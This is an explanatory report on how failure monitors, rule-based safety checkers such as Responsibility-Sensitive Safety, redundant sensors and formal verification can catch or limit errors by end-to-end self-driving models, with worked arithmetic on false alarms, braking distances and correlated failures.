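With the threshold set so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of safe moments, it warned before 50% of failures by the planner DriveTransformer, 73% of UniAD's and 71% of VAD's. When a warning came, it came about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average. The warning needed to stop short of a stationary obstacle, ignoring any delay before the brakes act, is:

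speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, must start braking about 0.8 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle at 30 mph, and about 1.9 seconds before at 67 mph. On average, the warnings therefore came early enough for city streets but too late for a motorway. False warnings during 5% of safe driving add up to three minutes in every hour.

A monitor may not need access to the network's internal features. Advani and colleagues trained one monitor on VAD's planning features, and it ranked failures above successes 84% of the time. Another, which used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, did so 90% of the time, and adding the internal features didn't improve it. Liang and colleagues' results also suggest this, because removing the features for the car's own motion and plan worsened their monitor's performance most.

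Some of these scores also make the monitors look better than they are. Advani and colleagues found that their monitors predicted heading errors well overall, mainly because these errors are more common in turns. Within sharp turns, the monitors performed close to chance. When failure was defined as passing within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, all the monitors they tested scored only about 70%.

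Xiong and colleagues counted false alarms per minute, which is closer to what a passenger would notice. Their best monitor combines a planner's internal features with the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. At one false alarm every two minutes, it caught 34% to 54% of the episodes in which one of four planners would have come within a metre of another road user. At one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. The test set contained only 50 minutes of driving, so they couldn't measure performance at one false alarm an hour.

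*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict when drivers will take back control from driver assistance, using 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people. At one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers, often by detecting that the driver was already braking or steering. Without those signals, it caught at most 2%. These figures show how much harder prediction becomes when false alarms must be kept to a tolerable rate, but they don't measure hallucinations, because drivers take over for many reasons besides a model's error.

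### One real alarm in 10,000

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when real errors are rare. Suppose a driving model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor catches 99% of these errors but also raises one false alarm an hour. Over 10,000 hours:

real alarms = 0.99

false alarms = 10,000

share of alarms that are real = 0.99 ÷ 10,000.99 ≈ 1 in 10,000

Someone who drives an hour a day would get a real alarm about once every 28 years, and would probably have started ignoring the alarms long before then.

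If a driving model makes one error in 10,000 hours, a monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 360 million checks for each error. For half its alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in those 360 million checks, whereas Liang and colleagues' threshold allowed one in every 20.

Combining monitors doesn't easily solve this. If the car reacts when any monitor raises an alarm, it catches more errors, but the false alarms can add up. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that this can happen with its own pair of detectors for robots. If the car reacts only when all the monitors agree, it has fewer false alarms but ignores any error that even one monitor misses.

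### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to set an alarm threshold with a mathematical guarantee, however good or bad the driving model is. In its general form, it produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability:

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the developer is willing to accept. To apply this to a monitor, a company could take 999 safe drives that it hadn't used in training and record the highest alarm score in each. It would sort the scores and set the threshold at the 990th. If the next safe drive is of the same kind, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most:

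10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

The guarantee depends on the new drive being "of the same kind" as the calibration drives. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means the new drive could swap places with any of the calibration drives without changing the statistics. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of it "all too common".

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 90% of the calibration drives were on dry roads, where 2% raise a false alarm, and 10% were in snow, where 32% do. The overall rate is 5%. In a month when half the drives are in snow, it becomes:

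0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this problem and discusses corrections that give some calibration data more weight. But these corrections require some idea of how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

Experiments show that the guarantee can fail. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested ordinary conformal prediction and a version designed to tolerate some change. Neither met the conditions for its guarantee, and they missed their 90% target in nearly all cases. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor for robots that keeps adjusting its threshold. False alarms occurred in 8% to 9% of successful runs in most simulated tests, but in 19% to 37% when several conditions changed together.

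A threshold set on safe drives limits false alarms but not missed failures. To guarantee that a monitor misses no more than 1% of failures, a company would need at least 99 recorded failures to calibrate it, and future failures would have to resemble them. The company may have no examples of the rarest hallucinations, and new kinds of failure would not resemble the recorded ones, so the guarantee is weakest for rare and new failures.

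### What the car can do after an alarm

The obvious response to an alarm is to brake. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to UniAD in a simulator and had the car brake to a standstill at the first alarm. Collisions fell from 64% of runs to 24%. They fell from 37% to 0.6% in runs with a stationary obstacle, but only from 85% to 56% in runs with an oncoming vehicle, because stopping doesn't get a car out of the way. Every run was an emergency, so the test couldn't measure the harm from stopping needlessly.

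Needless stops could easily cause about as many crashes as the monitor prevents. With 10,000 false alarms for every real one, this would happen if each needless stop had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally bad crash. The risk could well be higher on a motorway, where following drivers don't expect a stationary car. A car could also stop on a railway crossing. Pulling over isn't always safe either, as Cruise's robotaxi was pulling over when it dragged a pedestrian.

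A car could instead hand control to a simpler backup driver. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses one that steers around obstacles and keeps a safe distance from traffic ahead. The backup takes over when several recent checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, and returns control only after a run of safe results. In simulation with three end-to-end planners, ARGUS prevented 64% of violations. It also treats stopping in the wrong place as a hazard, so the backup takes over to get the car moving again. Too much caution can also stall a car. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), simulated cars with rigid safety margins got stuck in a "conservative deadlock" and succeeded in fewer than 13% of their drives.

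Asking a human can help because people are good at interpreting odd scenes. Filos and colleagues had their model request a demonstration whenever its uncertainty was high, and its success rate rose as it learned from the demonstrations. But the expert in their test was the simulator's autopilot, which was always available. A remote assistant for a real robotaxi needs time to understand the scene, so they can do little to prevent a collision a second or two away. The assistant can also be wrong, as in the Austin school bus incident.

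Frequent false alarms would also make remote help expensive. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. If each vehicle raised one false alarm an hour and each call took a minute, about 75 assistants would be busy all the time. If a blackout made every car call at once, those 75 assistants would need about an hour to answer every call.

For most uncertain alarms, the best response is probably one the car can easily undo, such as slowing down while a slower model or a person examines the scene. Slowing from 30 to 25 mph shortens the braking distance by about 31%, and a false alarm delays the passengers by only a few seconds.

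## Whether rules and redundancy can limit the harm

A safety layer checks whether the proposed path is dangerous, which is a narrower task than a monitor's task of establishing whether the driving model is wrong. The model proposes a path or a command, a simpler program checks it against physics and traffic rules, and a fallback takes over if the proposal fails. The check does not use the model's confidence, so the layer can stop a high-confidence error as easily as a low-confidence one, provided its own information about the road is correct.

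### How a checker corrects a command

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker attached to TFv6, an end-to-end model that uses cameras, lidar and radar. The model did not have to be retrained. The checker first collects what the model already outputs about the scene, including detected objects, radar readings and the planned path. Five rules then turn this into limits on acceleration, braking and steering. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed.

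For a red light or a pedestrian, the checker calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time:

safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is √160, or about 12.6 metres per second (28 mph). A car going faster must slow down. The checker chooses the permitted command closest to the one the model proposed, so a proposal that meets every limit goes through unchanged.

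The team tested this on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes that stage the same rare hazards with familiar and unfamiliar objects. With unfamiliar objects, the checker raised the success rate from 70.7% to 81.3%. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, because this checker can only slow the car or limit its steering.

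Other designs include a complete backup controller. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) explains that in a Simplex design, a verified safety controller runs alongside an unverified one that performs better, and the car switches to the verified controller when necessary.

### A formula for following distance

The best-known set of rules for such a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The paper starts from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can do nothing if its neighbour swerves into it. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

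For a car following another, RSS assumes a bad case. The car ahead suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only gently. The smallest safe gap is:

gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time and a the highest acceleration during that time. The gentlest braking by the car behind is b, and the hardest braking by the car ahead is B. (If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.) Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared:

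15 + 0.25 + 31² ÷ 8 − 30² ÷ 16 = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres

When the gap falls below this distance, the car behind must start braking within the response time, at 4 metres per second squared or more, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it will never hit the car ahead is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking still has just enough room to prevent a collision. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) confirmed this with a computer proof checker in *Slow Down, Move Over*.

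The guarantee holds only if the car ahead does not reverse or slow down faster than 8 metres per second squared, a limit it would exceed if it ran into a stopped truck. The car behind must respond in time and brake at least as hard as the guarantee assumes, which it may not be able to do on ice. It must also measure the gap and both speeds correctly.

RSS offers some protection against false predictions. Cruise's robotaxi hit the bus because its software predicted that the bus would keep moving. A following-distance rule does not rely on such a prediction, so it would have required earlier braking if the car had used the measured position of the bus's rear.

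Control barrier functions apply a similar idea to many kinds of limit. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the car is safe and negative when it isn't, such as the actual gap minus the safe gap. The checker then permits only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

If k is 0.5 per second, a 10-metre margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, and a 1-metre margin by at most 0.5 metres per second. The permitted rate falls to zero at the boundary, so a car that starts on the safe side stays there. The guarantee fails if the car measures the margin, h, wrongly or if no available command satisfies the condition, for instance because the brakes are too weak.

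### Needless braking and blocked swerves

Critics of such rules object that a car always preparing for a bad case will brake when no sensible driver would. At motorway speed, a car covers a 79-metre gap in 2.6 seconds, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves observe that people commonly keep much less than 45 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into the larger gap, and the car would have to slow down each time. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic situations for testing, calls the RSS distances "intentionally conservative".

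The checker on TFv6 had this kind of drawback. On Bench2Drive, the model succeeded on 99.0% of routes by itself and 94.8% with the checker, so failures rose from about 1 route in 100 to 5 in 100. The failures may include cars that only ran out of time.

The main reply is that the safe distance depends on numbers people can choose. Assuming that the car behind will brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4 shrinks the safe gap in the example from 79 metres to 19. Assuming that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly would raise it to 135 metres. Shorter gaps let traffic flow but make the guarantee fail more often, for example on a wet road. Mobileye wants regulators in each place to choose these numbers as part of defining reasonable risk.

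Rigid rules could also block a lawful swerve, such as pulling partly out of the lane to avoid a fallen ladder. RSS allows some of these maneuvers. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that two vehicles are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so passing a parked car at a proper distance doesn't trigger braking. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

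Patiño Idarraga and colleagues handle swerves with a checker that looks only for obstacles near the planned path. If the plan shows a sustained move to one side, the checker narrows the strip it examines and lets the car steer around the obstacle. But the checker is then relying on the model's plan, so a model that swerves around an imaginary obstacle gets the same leeway. In one test the model steered into the oncoming lane, and the checker found no acceptable command and stopped the car. This avoided a collision but left the car stuck, because the checker had no better path.

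### DriveSafer and the failures it left

A model that proposes better paths would give a checker less to reject. Sural and Rajkumar (2026) tried to achieve this in *DriveSafer* by building safety rules into both training and the final choice of path. They started from DiffusionDrive, a model that refines noisy versions of a few typical paths in two steps. On the NAVSIM benchmark, 653 of DiffusionDrive's 12,146 plans scored zero. Sural and Rajkumar call these failures catastrophic because the car hit something, left the road or went in a seriously wrong direction.

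They added three penalties to the original training loss:

total loss = original loss + λ₁ × off-road + λ₂ × too close + λ₃ × jerk

The off-road penalty is the share of points on the planned path that lie outside the drivable area. The second penalty applies when the path comes within a set distance of another road user, and grows as the gap shrinks. If the threshold were 3 metres, a path passing 2 metres away would add 1 to the sum, and one passing 5 metres away would add nothing. The third penalises sudden changes in acceleration. The λs set how much each penalty counts. The model also had to learn to predict where other road users would go, because DiffusionDrive only located their current positions.

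When the trained model drives, DriveSafer takes the model's top-ranked path and creates variants by changing the heading or speed by 5% or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the model's second- and third-ranked paths, scores every candidate using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and selects the safest.

| Catastrophic failures | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
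|---|---|---|
| Left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
| All others | 205 | 186 |
| Total | 653 | 340 |

Total failures fell by 48%, but nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Other failures, including collisions on the road, fell by only 9%.

Sural and Rajkumar don't explain why half the failures remained, but the difference between the two rows suggests a reason. DriveSafer takes the road's edges from a map and assumes the car's position is known to within a lane. But it has to predict where other vehicles and pedestrians will be, and a wrong prediction can give a dangerous path the best score. The variants also differ only slightly from the model's own paths, so they offer little help when the right response is quite different, such as an emergency stop that none of the model's top three paths includes.

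The training penalties are also crude because they represent the car and each road user as single points, which leaves out the length of a truck. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of the penalties and the choice among paths, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### When the checker never sees the pedestrian

The main weakness of a safety layer is that it will approve a path through a pedestrian it hasn't detected. The RSS formula calculates a minimum safe distance, which is no use without a measured gap to compare it with. *Causal Scene Narration* points out that RSS, control barrier functions and Simplex switching all work with distances and speeds, and are not designed to detect hallucinated parts of a scene. A false object causes the opposite problem, because a correct rule will make the car brake unnecessarily.

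This is why many engineers want separate sensors and separately trained models. For example, in one scene simulated by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, TFv6 accelerated toward a painted wall that it had mistaken for open road. The checker, which uses radar to detect any solid object whether or not the cameras have recognised it, stopped the car.

The arithmetic looks excellent at first. Suppose two perception channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each miss something critical once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is:

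1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Mobileye uses this reasoning for its own two channels. But some situations may defeat both. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, give a formula for two channels with the same failure rate p:

joint failure rate ≈ s × p + p²

Here s is the correlation between the failures, which for rare events is roughly the share of one channel's failures that the other has too. If the channels share 1% of their failures:

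0.01 × 1/10,000 + 1/100,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

The second channel then makes joint failures only 100 times rarer than single ones, rather than 10,000 times. To reach Mobileye's target of 10 million hours between failures, the channels could share no more than about 1 in 1,100 of their failures.

Two channels may also disagree about whether an obstacle is real, and NVIDIA's arbiter has to resolve such disagreements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three channels and a majority vote, so that a missed or falsely detected object affects the car only if two channels make the same error at once. They argue that developers could then test each channel on roughly 100,000 hours of driving, rather than the whole system on a billion hours.

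That saving depends on the channels' failures being nearly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that sensors fail differently. In fog, for example, a camera may miss a car while lidar registers a false object. Gottschalk and colleagues reply that the channels must be proved to share few enough failures, which takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. This is a strong objection to using redundancy to reduce testing, but it doesn't show that redundancy fails to make cars safer.

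### How often networks share their errors

Gottschalk and colleagues measured shared errors in small networks that classified handwritten letters and small photographs. When two networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66. Giving one network an extra layer made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, two channels that each failed once in 10,000 hours would fail together about once in 17,000 hours, so the second would add very little.

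The networks made the most similar errors where they were most confident, with correlations close to 1. Where they were least certain, the correlations were between 0.23 and 0.45. This suggests that redundancy would help least against hallucinations, which are confident errors, although these networks were far simpler than a driving model. Training the networks to make different mistakes helped slightly, but pushing this further made them less accurate.

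*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models agree on wrong answers more often when they share a developer or a basic design, and also when they are more accurate. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that errors were positively correlated in every pair of models it compared on the same data. If driving models behave the same way, two highly accurate networks trained on similar recordings may share most of their remaining failures.

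Using different sensors seems to help more than using different networks. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a view of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a real camera detector with a lidar detector, object by object, on the nuScenes recordings. The last column shows the results expected if the errors were independent.

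| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |

The correlation is about 0.16 for nearby objects and 0.31 for pedestrians. Both are well below the figures for networks that share an image, but far above the 1% in the example. These miss rates are high because they come from single frames and include distant and partly hidden objects. A car gets many chances to detect a pedestrian as it approaches, so the figures don't measure how often both sensors would miss someone until it was too late.

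Separate sensors may also depend on the same software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy can fail when a fault affects several sensors together, or corrupts or delays the data before the car combines it. For example, if the software matches a frozen camera frame with fresh lidar data, it may get a moving car's position wrong. Extra sensors also don't help when all of them detect a hazard but the driving model misjudges it, so a car with redundant sensors still needs rules for its path.

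### What a proof can cover

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every input in a stated range. For a driving network, engineers might try to prove that changing the brightness of any pixel in a particular image by up to 1% cannot move the planned path by more than 10 centimetres. Such a proof would rule out one kind of fragile behaviour around that image, but it would not cover other images or show that the original path was safe.

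A network's size is one obstacle to verifying it. In many networks, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, which changes the calculation. A network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved safety properties for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 neurons each. Later tools have verified image networks with millions of parameters, but mostly for small changes to individual images. Alpamayo 2 Edge, the version small enough for a car, has 2 billion parameters.

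Even a much faster verifier would need a precise statement to prove. The aircraft networks took in a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of another plane, so the researchers could define a dangerous situation exactly. A driving network takes in pixels, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers therefore can't state "the network detects every pedestrian" in a form a verifier could prove.

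The checker is much easier to verify than the learned model. Strauss and Mitsch proved that the RSS following rule prevents collisions in their mathematical model of two cars, then converted the model into Python code while preserving the proof. They also derived monitors that test whether real driving still fits the model. For example, if the car ahead brakes harder than the proof assumed, the monitor can flag that the guarantee no longer applies. But the monitor relies on the car's own measurements, so it cannot detect a pedestrian whom every sensor has missed.
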